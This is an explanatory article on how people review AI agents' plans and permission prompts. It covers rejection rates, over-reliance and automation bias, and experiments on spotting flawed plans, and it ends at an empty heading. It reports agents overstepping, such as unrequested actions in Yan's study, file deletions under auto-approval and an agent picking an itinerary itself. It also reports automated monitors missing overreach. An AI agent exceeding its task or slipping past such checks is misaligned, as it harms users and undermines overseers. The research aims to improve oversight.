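# How people review AI-generated plans at work, and when they accept them

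## What does it mean to review an AI's plan before it runs?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, such as searching a database, editing a file, filling in a web form or sending an email. Chatbots that only answer questions and programs that only complete the line of code someone is typing are not agents in this sense. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into commands.

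Many agents first write a plan, an ordered list of the steps they propose to take. In some products, the agent can't start work until a person has reviewed the whole plan and decided whether to accept, change or reject it, which is called plan approval. In step approval, a person decides whether to allow a single action when the agent is about to take it, usually through a permission prompt. People review whole plans differently from single steps.

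An invented case from an accounts department shows what there is to review. On 5 April a finance manager asks an agent to pay the company's overdue supplier invoices. The agent proposes six steps:

1. Find overdue invoices.
2. Match them to purchase orders.
3. Remove disputed invoices.
4. Draft the payments.
5. Submit the payments.
6. Notify the suppliers.

The plan's one flaw is that the agent treats an invoice as overdue more than thirty days after its printed date, ignoring the payment terms the company agreed with each supplier. An invoice dated 1 March with sixty-day terms is due on 30 April, but the agent puts it on the list and the company pays it 25 days early. Another invoice, dated 20 March with fourteen-day terms, was due on 3 April and is late, but the agent leaves it off the list because it is only sixteen days old.

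### From plan to action

A plan has no effect until software turns its steps into commands. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) built an assistant for everyday jobs such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Its plans are numbered lists up to three levels deep, with the details under each main step. After planning, the agent takes the main steps in order and converts each into a single action by picking a tool from a fixed list and filling in its parameters, such as an account number or an amount. The person sees the predicted action on a card and can let it proceed, send a comment so that the agent tries again, or choose the tool and fill in the parameters by hand. The limit of one action per main step matters to anyone editing the plan, because a step that combines two actions may lose one of them in the conversion.

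In the invoice case, step 1 would become a search of the accounting system for unpaid invoices dated before 6 March. The date filter in that command is the first visible sign of the flaw, which nobody could have found in the six lines above.

In commercial products, approving a plan can also decide how much of the later work the person reviews. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the manual for the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes a "plan mode" in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. The agent may therefore have run commands before the person reviews the plan, but in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the person approves. The person can send the plan back for more work, or rewrite it in a text editor. There are normally two ways to approve it. The person can choose to review every edit, or switch the session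 to "auto mode", where a second AI model checks actions instead. The same keystroke approves the plan and makes this choice. A finance manager who picked the equivalent of auto mode for the invoice run would probably never see the date filter.

During the work or later, the person can look at the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses this word for everything a system displays about its progress: the planned steps, descriptions of each action and the reason for it, summaries, citations, and screenshots. Screenshots and logged commands deserve more trust than stated reasons because they record something that happened. A stated reason is more text from the model, and it may not match the process that led to the action.

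### Why the invoice plan reads well

The six steps are all jobs that accounts staff do, in roughly the order they would do them, and none is missing. Step 3 even looks prudent, since a careless assistant would presumably not think of disputed invoices. The error is in the meaning of "overdue", and a reader who knows the right meaning will supply it without noticing. Step 2 adds to the reassurance because purchase orders often state the payment terms, but the agent may well have the purchase order open and use it only to compare goods and amounts.

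Someone could still notice the flaw. A clerk who deals with these suppliers every week knows which of them gives sixty days, and might stop at that name among the draft payments. Whoever watches the company's cash might find the total too high. The engineer who connected the agent to the accounting system can read the date filter, but may not know that terms differ between suppliers. The finance manager, who has the authority to approve, may know the terms only in outline and see only the six lines. The person who knows enough to recognize the flaw can easily be someone who doesn't see the part of the agent's work that shows it.

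### Four forms of oversight

How much of the flaw is visible also depends on when someone looks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, most of them daily. They found four forms of oversight: limits set in advance, co-planning, watching the work, and review afterwards. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewers had asked what people do before, during and after an agent's run, which partly explains why the answers fall into this order. The researchers call the scheme a useful organising device. An accounts department could oversee an agent at the same four points, but we can't tell from interviews with heavy users of coding tools how often people there would use each one.

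Setting limits in advance, which the researchers call a priori control, happens before the agent has a task. Developers write standing instructions, rule out certain code libraries, or list things the agent must never delete. At this point they can see their own rules and the failures they have met or can imagine, but not the choices a particular task will require, because the agent hasn't made any yet. They may also know little about the agent. One developer was unsure what reasoning the agents used, and another had received an agent that a different team had set up. For the invoices, a single standing rule (take the due date from the supplier's agreed terms) would remove the flaw entirely, but someone has to think of it first, and the people most likely to do so have already been embarrassed by early payments.

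In co-planning, the person and the agent write and revise the plan together. The developers questioned the agent's choices, split big tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important code themselves to show what they wanted. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system that shows an editable plan before it acts, and lists as one benefit that people can add what they already know about how to do the task. Reviewers can see the approach at this stage, and changing it takes only time, but they can't see the decisions that the plan leaves unstated. A developer gave Dhanorkar and colleagues the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent that follows this description literally writes a fixed stop into the code, but the developer wanted a setting for how long the stop lasts, which the description, though accurate, didn't mention. Similarly,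 "find overdue invoices" doesn't specify how the agent decides that an invoice is overdue. A clerk is more likely to ask about that than a manager with six other approvals waiting.

Watching the work, or real-time monitoring, means following the log and the agent's stated reasoning as it acts, and pausing or stopping it if necessary. The developers in this study rarely did it, perhaps because they mostly handed over small tasks; one of them said a run usually took a minute or less. An observer would see the date filter in step 1 only while it stayed on the screen. They also can't see whether a stated reason is the true one. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons a tenth of the time, and sounded just as confident when it was. Some of the work may also be hidden. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a practitioner said that nobody can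 really perceive what sub-agents (helper agents that a main agent starts) are doing or what instructions they are using. Another developer in the Dhanorkar interviews found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. With payments, starting again works only up to step 5, because after that the money has been sent.

The developers talked most about reviewing afterwards, or post hoc review. The person can then examine the real result, such as changed files, test results or, for the invoices, a list of completed payments, but the reasons behind it are harder to recover. Developers said they had only a surface understanding of code they hadn't written, and they had to reread all of it after every repair by the agent. Some saved effort by judging the result from the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. This doesn't help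 with the invoices, because the fault was in the plan itself. The agent did exactly what it proposed, so comparing the payments with the plan reveals nothing wrong.

### Names for the ways reliance goes wrong

A manager who approves the invoice plan is over-relying on the agent. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A manager who rejected a sound plan and paid the invoices by hand would be under-relying. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more widely, to include handing over a task that one should have kept, and treats it as typically unintentional. Both terms describe what a person did in relation to whether the AI was right. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone who accepts everything from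 a very accurate system will therefore score well without having judged anything.

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow from it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, made this distinction for the automation of the time, such as autopilots and ship navigation systems. An operator can trust a system and still not use it, perhaps because it takes too long to switch on. They call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and use "overtrust" and "distrust" for trust that is too high or too low.

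Approving plans requires calibrated trust in the more demanding sense, which means trusting output when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong, case by case. If an agent gets nine plans in ten right, a manager can know that rate exactly and still not know which plan is wrong. He and colleagues turn this case-by-case sense into a yes-or-no measure. A person counts as calibrated on a plan if they trust it and experts gave it five, the top mark, or if they distrust it and experts gave it anything lower. A manager who trusts the invoice plan is not calibrated on it, however sensible their general opinion of the agent.

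Two further terms concern why people over-rely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Complacency is closer to a lapse of attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) say it occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A complacent manager approves the payment run between two meetings and never opens the supplier records. A manager with automation bias may read "sixty days" in the contract and go with the agent's list anyway. The two are often harder to separate in real cases, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat them as overlapping, with attention central to both.

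Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite what that information shows. In Skitka's laboratory task, students flew a simulated aircraft while an automated aid announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The researchers had told them that the gauges were always right but the aid was not always right. When a gauge went red and the aid stayed silent, a student who did not react made an omission error. A student made a commission error by following a recommendation from the aid that the instruments contradicted.

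The invoice plan can lead to both kinds of error. Paying the sixty-day supplier in April is a commission error because the manager followed the agent's list although the contract showed otherwise. Leaving the fourteen-day supplier unpaid is an omission error because nothing on the screen pointed to that invoice. A reviewer can catch the first error by checking each payment on the list against the supplier's terms. To catch the second, they have to search the ledger for late invoices that the agent left off the list.

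## When do people examine a plan or step, and when do they just accept it?

The finance manager can't catch either error in the invoice plan without stopping to check, and people seem to stop far more often at whole plans than at single steps. The largest set of figures comes from Claude Code users. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that they reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, but only 3% of the permission requests for single actions.

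These figures come from people doing real work, nearly all of it in software. But Anthropic was about to replace most permission prompts with an automated check, and it used the announcement to argue for the change. It took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

Many users had also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python script can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command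 can. 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

The 3% therefore covers only the prompts that people had not yet switched off. It also reflects a way of working that is disappearing, since recent versions of Claude Code start most new sessions in auto mode, according to Anthropic's manual.

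### Why people reject four plans in ten

A rejected plan isn't necessarily bad, because rejecting it can be a way to ask for more work on it. In Claude Code, the option to reject a plan is labeled "No, keep planning". *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes another coding agent that lets users either approve the plan or send it back with feedback.

Neither agent has an option to refuse a plan outright. A developer who likes four steps of a plan but wants a different code library in the fifth counts toward the 39%, as does one who has just thought of a new requirement. Some of the rejections must come from developers catching mistakes, but nobody can tell how many from the total.

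The figure also doesn't show how many tasks had a rejected plan. If each revised version counts as a new plan, and people always approve one version in the end, then 100 plans with 39 rejections belong to 61 tasks. The rejections could come from 39 tasks with one rejection each, which is almost two thirds of the tasks, or from 13 tasks with three rejections each, which is about a fifth.

Plan reviews and permission prompts also involve different people at different moments. A user normally has to switch plan mode on, presumably because the task is hard enough to need a plan and they want to read it. A permission prompt appears without the user asking for it, often in the middle of other work. Sending a plan back takes a sentence or two and usually produces a better plan, whereas refusing a command delays a job the person wants finished. Some of the gap between 39% and 3% would probably remain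 even if people read plans and prompts with equal care.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention

The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people review permission requests, because it depends heavily on how many of the requests are bad. If a careful person would refuse ten of 1,000 requests, a perfect reviewer would approve 990 of them, or 99%, while someone who never reads them would approve all 1,000. Users who approve 97% refuse more requests than the perfect reviewer would, but they may still approve all ten bad ones.

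Few of the actions Claude Code proposes seem to warrant rejection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an automated check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and Anthropic counted even those as false alarms. The check is an imperfect measure, since it missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Still, a careful reader would probably have approved nearly everything in the large sample. The same post says users accepted 93% of prompts, so rejections had fallen from 7% to 3% by August. That could be because users grew more used to approving prompts or because the agent behaved better.

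To measure a reviewer's attention, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous and what share of those the reviewer stops, called the catch rate. Anthropic planted a dangerous command among the prompts that paid testers reviewed, and most of the testers approved it.

People who work outside software do distinguish between required and excessive actions, at least over a short session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assigned tasks required 11 of the day's 18 actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people decided on every action separately. They approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the excessive ones, so they were not approving everything by reflex.

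Their approval also varied among the seven excessive actions. Most of the group (88%) let the agent make an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. About a third approved each of the other five, including reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. Some approvals may have been deliberate, because a traveller might welcome the phone call, and Yan classed an action as excessive if the task didn't call for it. The study was also a paid session of about eleven minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. Participants saw only eighteen prompts, while Anthropic describes developers seeing dozens or hundreds a day.

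### What changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer steps by hand and interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by their number of past sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking about each step, in roughly 20% of sessions. People with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

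Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. A newcomer who approves each action can reject a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Someone who auto-approves actions has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad one, so a rise in both auto-approval and interruptions would suggest active monitoring. The company concluded that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

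The same numbers are also consistent with a loss of scrutiny. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users don't interrupt the agent in more than 90% of turns. Auto-approve removes the check on every action in a session, while the extra interruptions affect only about four more turns in a hundred. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. When Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 of them by reason, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

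Anthropic offers two further explanations for the trends: experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however they oversee the work, and newcomers approved steps partly because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. A third possibility is that the heaviest users were different from the start. The comparison covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day.

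Intervening less can also be a sensible response to a better agent. Between August and December, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Independent logs suggest that much of the scrutiny comes after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers, most of them using Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they pushed back in their next message with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Interruptions are therefore a poor measure of how much people object. However, pushback doesn't always mean that the developer reviewed the work, since someone can report a crash without having read any of it. The sample also consists of early adopters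 willing to publish their logs, and a language model classified the messages.

Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65% of what the agent produced in sessions where it wrote nearly all the committed code, compared with 56% in sessions where the person and the agent both contributed. The researchers could not tell whether the agent's work was better in the sessions where it wrote nearly everything or whether users checked it less closely.

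Some users who turn the prompts off do come to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and auto-approval played a part in 80 of them. Prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything inside the script. The researchers concluded that too many uninformative prompts push people towards always allowing. These reports can't show how often auto-approval goes wrong, because people seldom report sessions that went well.

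Anthropic's figures show that experienced users check fewer actions in advance, but whether they catch as many errors by watching probably depends on how long the turn lasts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to step in. In January, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a log for that long.

### What developers report about their own attention

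Salerno and colleagues held 18 interviews with software practitioners and then surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
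| They look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| They are more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

People scrutinize a request most when the agent wants to write or delete something, or when the request surprises them. When an agent asks to delete something, one interviewee asks it why and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion personally. People also consider whether a request fits the task, and 67.3% were less likely to grant one that didn't. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to let an agent read than do other things, but 61.7% would never give it access to sensitive data.

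These habits would do little to catch the error in the invoice plan. The request to search for unpaid invoices contains the wrong date filter, but it would get the least attention because it only reads data and fits the task. The request to submit the payments would get more attention, but by then the manager would be looking at amounts and supplier names, not at the date filter applied several steps earlier.

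People pay less attention to a prompt they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. One interviewee worried about the requests at first but, after enough similar ones, "I stopped caring". Time pressure can make people skip review altogether. A developer with three hours to deliver said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. Several others relaxed when the agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, and 82.2% of the survey respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled setting. That seems reasonable as long as the sandbox contains the damage, but a sandbox around an accounting agent would have to let payments out.

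These findings are self-reported, and the answers aren't entirely consistent. In another part of the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online communities, who may hold stronger opinions about permissions than most users. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people become less careful than the third who admitted it. They also warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference, since the person may just have been tired or in a hurry. A tool that learns from a user's past clicks could keep applying choices the user made in those conditions.

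### Who makes the planning decisions

People who use coding agents make most of the decisions about what to do and leave most of the decisions about how to do it to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the person or the agent. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

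This division may help explain the gap between the two rejection rates. A plan concerns choices that users consider their own, in terms they understand, while a permission prompt usually concerns a choice they have already left to the agent. But an execution detail can include a decision about the goal, as the date filter in the invoice search does, and a manager who leaves the commands to the agent also leaves it that decision.

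People who know the subject hand over more work at a time. In sessions that the model rated as expert, the agent took about 12 actions per user message, compared with five in novice sessions. Expertise meant command of the task, so an accountant who had never used Python but told the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counted as an expert. Expert sessions also succeeded more often, though most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels.

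The study does not quite show that experts can safely check less often because they give better instructions. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so the link between expertise and good oversight is partly built into the measure. Anthropic also could not observe what happened to the work after the session, when a missed error would be discovered.

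### Evidence from outside software

Nobody seems to have published comparable rejection rates from live use of office, research or customer-service agents. Anthropic's February study did cover a wider range of work, with nearly a million single actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These figures are upper limits on how often people examined an action, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mistakenly recorded human involvement, and a person can be involved without examining anything. Software accounted for nearly half of the actions, and customer service, sales and finance for only a few percent each. Anthropic expects the move from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking an agent's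 output takes as much expertise as producing it.

The closest office comparison to the 39% comes from a laboratory study, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 spreadsheet users tried a prototype plan mode for Microsoft Excel. The agent first asked questions about the task, then proposed a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. Ten of the 24 people changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly in the pane built for editing. Six used a button that runs the plan up to a chosen step, so they could look at the result before continuing. Yet 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps.

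Ten in 24 people is 42%, which is close to the Claude Code figure, but that figure is a share of plans. The tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a film, were also easy and had no right answer. The participants had just taken a tutorial on the plan pane and were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which would tend to make them more attentive than usual.

People who accepted the first plan may have had good reason to. They had already answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and stated an average of about four requirements while answering them, compared with fewer than one after seeing the plan. Kumar and colleagues found that people refined their spreadsheets less afterwards than with a version of the agent that started work immediately, and that the finished workbooks were much the same.

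## Do people who read a plan find its errors?

The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code plans doesn't measure how many faulty plans people catch. To test how well people spot faults, He and colleagues gave 248 people six plans of known quality, which the researchers' AI assistant had written for everyday tasks.

### Three good plans and three bad ones

The participants were crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. Each worked through the same six requests: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and acted in a simulation, so no real money moved. Participants earned £8.10 an hour, plus 5p for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

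The experiment varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could supervise the agent while it worked. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people each. People who could edit the plan could rewrite, add or delete steps, split one main step into two, and open a list of every action available to the agent. Those who supervised saw each action before it ran and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. One group did both, and another only read the plan and received the result.

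At the planning stage, everyone answered yes or no to whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome. The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5, including the ones that participants had edited. A 5 meant that the plan covered all the requirements and gave all the necessary details. They then scored each answer with their yes-or-no measure of calibrated trust, which as a formula is:

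calibrated trust = I(trust = yes and grade = 5) + I(trust = no and grade < 5)

I equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The two statements can't both be true, so a person scores 1 or 0 on each plan. A group's average is the share of its judgements that matched the grades. The formula is strict, because people are supposed to distrust even a plan that covers every requirement but has one wrong detail, which gets a 4.

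### People trusted good and bad plans about equally

Calibrated trust averaged about 0.50 in all four groups. Someone who trusted all six of the agent's plans without reading them would also score 0.50, because three of the six were correct.

The table gives the results by task. In the last two columns, the first figure is for people who did not supervise the agent and the second for people who did.

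| Task | Grade of the agent's plan | Calibrated trust, lowest to highest group | Correct results, no plan editing | Correct results, with plan editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0%, 0% | 10%, 13% |
| Credit card | 3 | 0.11 to 0.21 | 78%, 72% | 66%, 75% |
| Television repair | 3 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 44%, 42% | 36%, 52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 0.80 to 0.97 | 95%, 89% | 75%, 82% |
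| Flights | 5 | 0.82 to 0.90 | 98%, 91% | 92%, 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 6%, 23% | 3%, 22% |

People mostly trusted the plans, whether they were correct or flawed. The two groups that couldn't edit the plans are the easiest to compare, because everyone in them judged identical plans. Averaged over the tasks, they distrusted the three flawed plans about 13% of the time and the three correct plans about as often. Across all participants, the correlation between trusting a plan and the plan's grade was only 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

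Editing didn't help, though He and colleagues had expected it to because looking for things to fix might make people more critical. The only significant difference was on the alarm task, where people who could edit were worse calibrated than people who couldn't. The researchers' explanation is that the plans were plausible, since they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant found the planning hard and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

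### Editing repaired one plan and damaged others

Of the 121 people in the two groups that could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing helped a little on the currency task, where the average grade rose from 2 to between 2.3 and 2.4, and 10% to 13% of people got a correct result, compared with none without editing. On the three tasks where the plans were already correct, editing lowered the average grade from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The harm was clearest on the alarm task, where 75% to 82% of results were correct with editing, compared with 89% to 95% without.

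The deletions are probably part of the reason. Participants used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined, and one click removed a step and everything under it. The agent took the times and amounts for its commands from lines such as "get the alarm setting information", but those lines look like padding to a reader, and one participant complained that the plans were far too detailed.

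People who could edit also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. The lower confidence would have been useful if it had been specific to the flawed plans. The group that both edited and supervised got 56% of its results right and the group that did neither got 54%, which is not a significant difference.

### Some errors are hard to see in a plan

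The currency task shows how hard an error could be to spot. The user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars, and then to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan has two main steps, to log in to the account and to "conduct foreign exchange transactions". The purchase and the sale are listed under the second step, each with the right amount. The plan includes everything the user asked for, but this agent performs only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

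Splitting the second step in two fixes the plan. The interface had a button for this, and a tutorial had explained the rule, but most people who could edit the plan didn't split the step. People who could only supervise the agent couldn't fix the problem, because they couldn't add a step once the agent had started.

The other two bad plans also fitted the software poorly. In the credit card task, the user gave only the last five digits of the card number, and the plan had no step for looking up the rest, so the agent used those five digits as the whole number. In the television repair task, the last step told the agent to send the user the reservation number, as the user had asked, but no action on the agent's list could do that. In the run the researchers describe, the agent submitted the repair request twice.

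A person who compared these three plans with the three requests, which is how most people would review a plan, could reasonably have approved all of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether newcomers notice technical faults than of whether people notice that an agent has misunderstood them. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) sorts plan errors into six kinds: misunderstanding the goal, missing a sub-task, breaking a constraint, putting steps in an impossible order, using a tool wrongly, and inventing things that don't exist. The person who made the request is well placed to find the first three, but finding the last three often requires knowledge of the software. The wrong meaning of "overdue" in the invoice plan is a misunderstanding of the goal, so finding it requires knowledge of the suppliers rather than the software.

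### Other errors arise only when the agent acts

The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but only 3% to 6% of the unsupervised results were. The plan was to draw up several itineraries, have the user choose one, and book hotels for it. In the unsupervised runs, the agent chose the first itinerary itself and booked hotels for it, although only the second matched the request. A person reading the plan could not have found this error, because the itineraries did not exist yet.

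Supervision helped here because people could see and replace the agent's choice before it took effect, but only 22% to 23% of the supervised results were correct. To notice the problem, a person had to compare the chosen route with a long request that listed seven attractions, the travel times, a fixed date for one visit and a price limit for hotels.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in other tasks. Of 717 cases in which the agent started from a plan with the top grade, 235 ended in a wrong result. In almost half of these, the agent picked the right action but filled in a wrong value, such as a time or an account number. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a usable action. For this agent, a reviewer who approved only plans with the top grade would still have got a wrong result about a third of the time.

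In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, employees of a large technology firm had similar trouble with a web-browsing agent. They could edit its plan before it started, watch it work and take over the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two people realized this.

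The agent made these errors by guessing when information was missing from the website. A plan could at most have covered the possibility, for example with a line on what to do if a price was missing. The invoice error falls between the two types because it already exists when the agent writes the plan but becomes visible only in the date filter.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

He and colleagues measured trust by asking people whether a plan would lead to a correct outcome, but they compared the answers with experts' grades of the plans, which don't always match the outcomes. The credit card plan had a grade of only 3, yet it gave a correct result 78% of the time without human involvement. The 79% of people in that group who trusted it had made a reasonable prediction, but the formula counted them as wrong. The plan for Japan had the top grade and failed 94% of the time without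 human involvement, but the formula counted the 81% who trusted it as right.

The currency task doesn't have this problem. Its plan had a low grade and never gave a correct result unless someone edited it. Between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it. This is the study's strongest evidence that people accept a plan that will fail, although it comes from a single plan with a technical fault.

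The choice of tasks also makes it hard to separate the effect of a plan's flaws from that of the task's risk. In a pilot, nine people rated how risky ten tasks felt, and the researchers picked three from the riskier half and three from the safer half. All three risky tasks had flawed plans, and all three safe ones had correct plans. If people are warier of payments than of alarms, they would distrust the flawed plans more often for reasons unrelated to the flaws. The equal rates of distrust suggest that neither risk nor quality made much difference, but opposing effects could have cancelled out. For instance, the request for Japan was so long that people may have doubted a correct plan because they had so much to check.

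Participants trusted a plan less when they personally rated the task as riskier. The correlation was −0.29, much stronger than the one between trust and quality. It's hard to interpret, though, because doubting a plan may lead someone to rate the task as riskier.

The setting also differed from work in ways that probably lowered people's performance. The participants were unfamiliar with the agent, could lose only a few pence, and were handling somebody else's request. At work, people often review a plan to add something they want, but the fixed requests left little room for that. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly criticize oversight research in general because much of it consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

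### Later experiments found more errors caught, but not reliably

People do better when the plan contains everything they need to check it. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 crowd workers each judged two plans by the language model GPT-4o, one correct and one wrong, for a puzzle in which a robot moves balls between rooms. Each line of a plan is one movement, so a patient reader can track the balls and see whether they end up in the right place. Participants judged an average of 1.52 of the two plans correctly, or 76%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

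In another round, participants could have the model rewrite the plan from a line they chose, then judged the new version. Their accuracy fell to 69%, a drop small enough to be chance. There is no evidence here that asking for a revision makes people better judges. Chen and colleagues suspect that people assumed the model had corrected itself and read the second version less critically.

The study also reports that explanations raised accuracy to 88%. But these explanations told participants whether the plan was correct before they decided, so the result doesn't show that explanations help people find errors. Surprisingly, 12% of the judgements were still wrong, presumably because some participants weren't reading. This could affect any study with crowd workers.

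Writing tasks are closer to office work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 crowd workers review plans for jobs such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans had one deliberate fault: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Each plan came with a finished draft, and any fault in the plan also appeared in the draft. The researchers checked whether participants' written feedback identified the fault or, for sound plans, correctly found none. Participants were less accurate on the flawed plans than on the sound ones.

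The study mainly tested whether making people stop and think before giving feedback would help. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. A second had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. The group that only looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and the paper recommends that exercise. However, its result was significantly better than only the second group's. No exercise significantly reduced over-reliance compared with doing no exercise.

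The paper's accuracy results also conflict. In the raw results, the group that looked for assumptions was the most accurate of the four. In an appendix that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, it was the least accurate, at 33% compared with 52% for the group without an exercise. The appendix also reverses the result for flawed and sound plans, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in that analysis. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence for any of the exercises.

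Participants saw the plan and the draft together, so it isn't clear which one led them to the faults they did find. In separate interviews with 12 people, Ghosh and colleagues found that four read the plan first, five started with the draft, and three used the plan mainly for reference. People who have a finished text may see little reason to study the plan behind it.

### People who use AI every day

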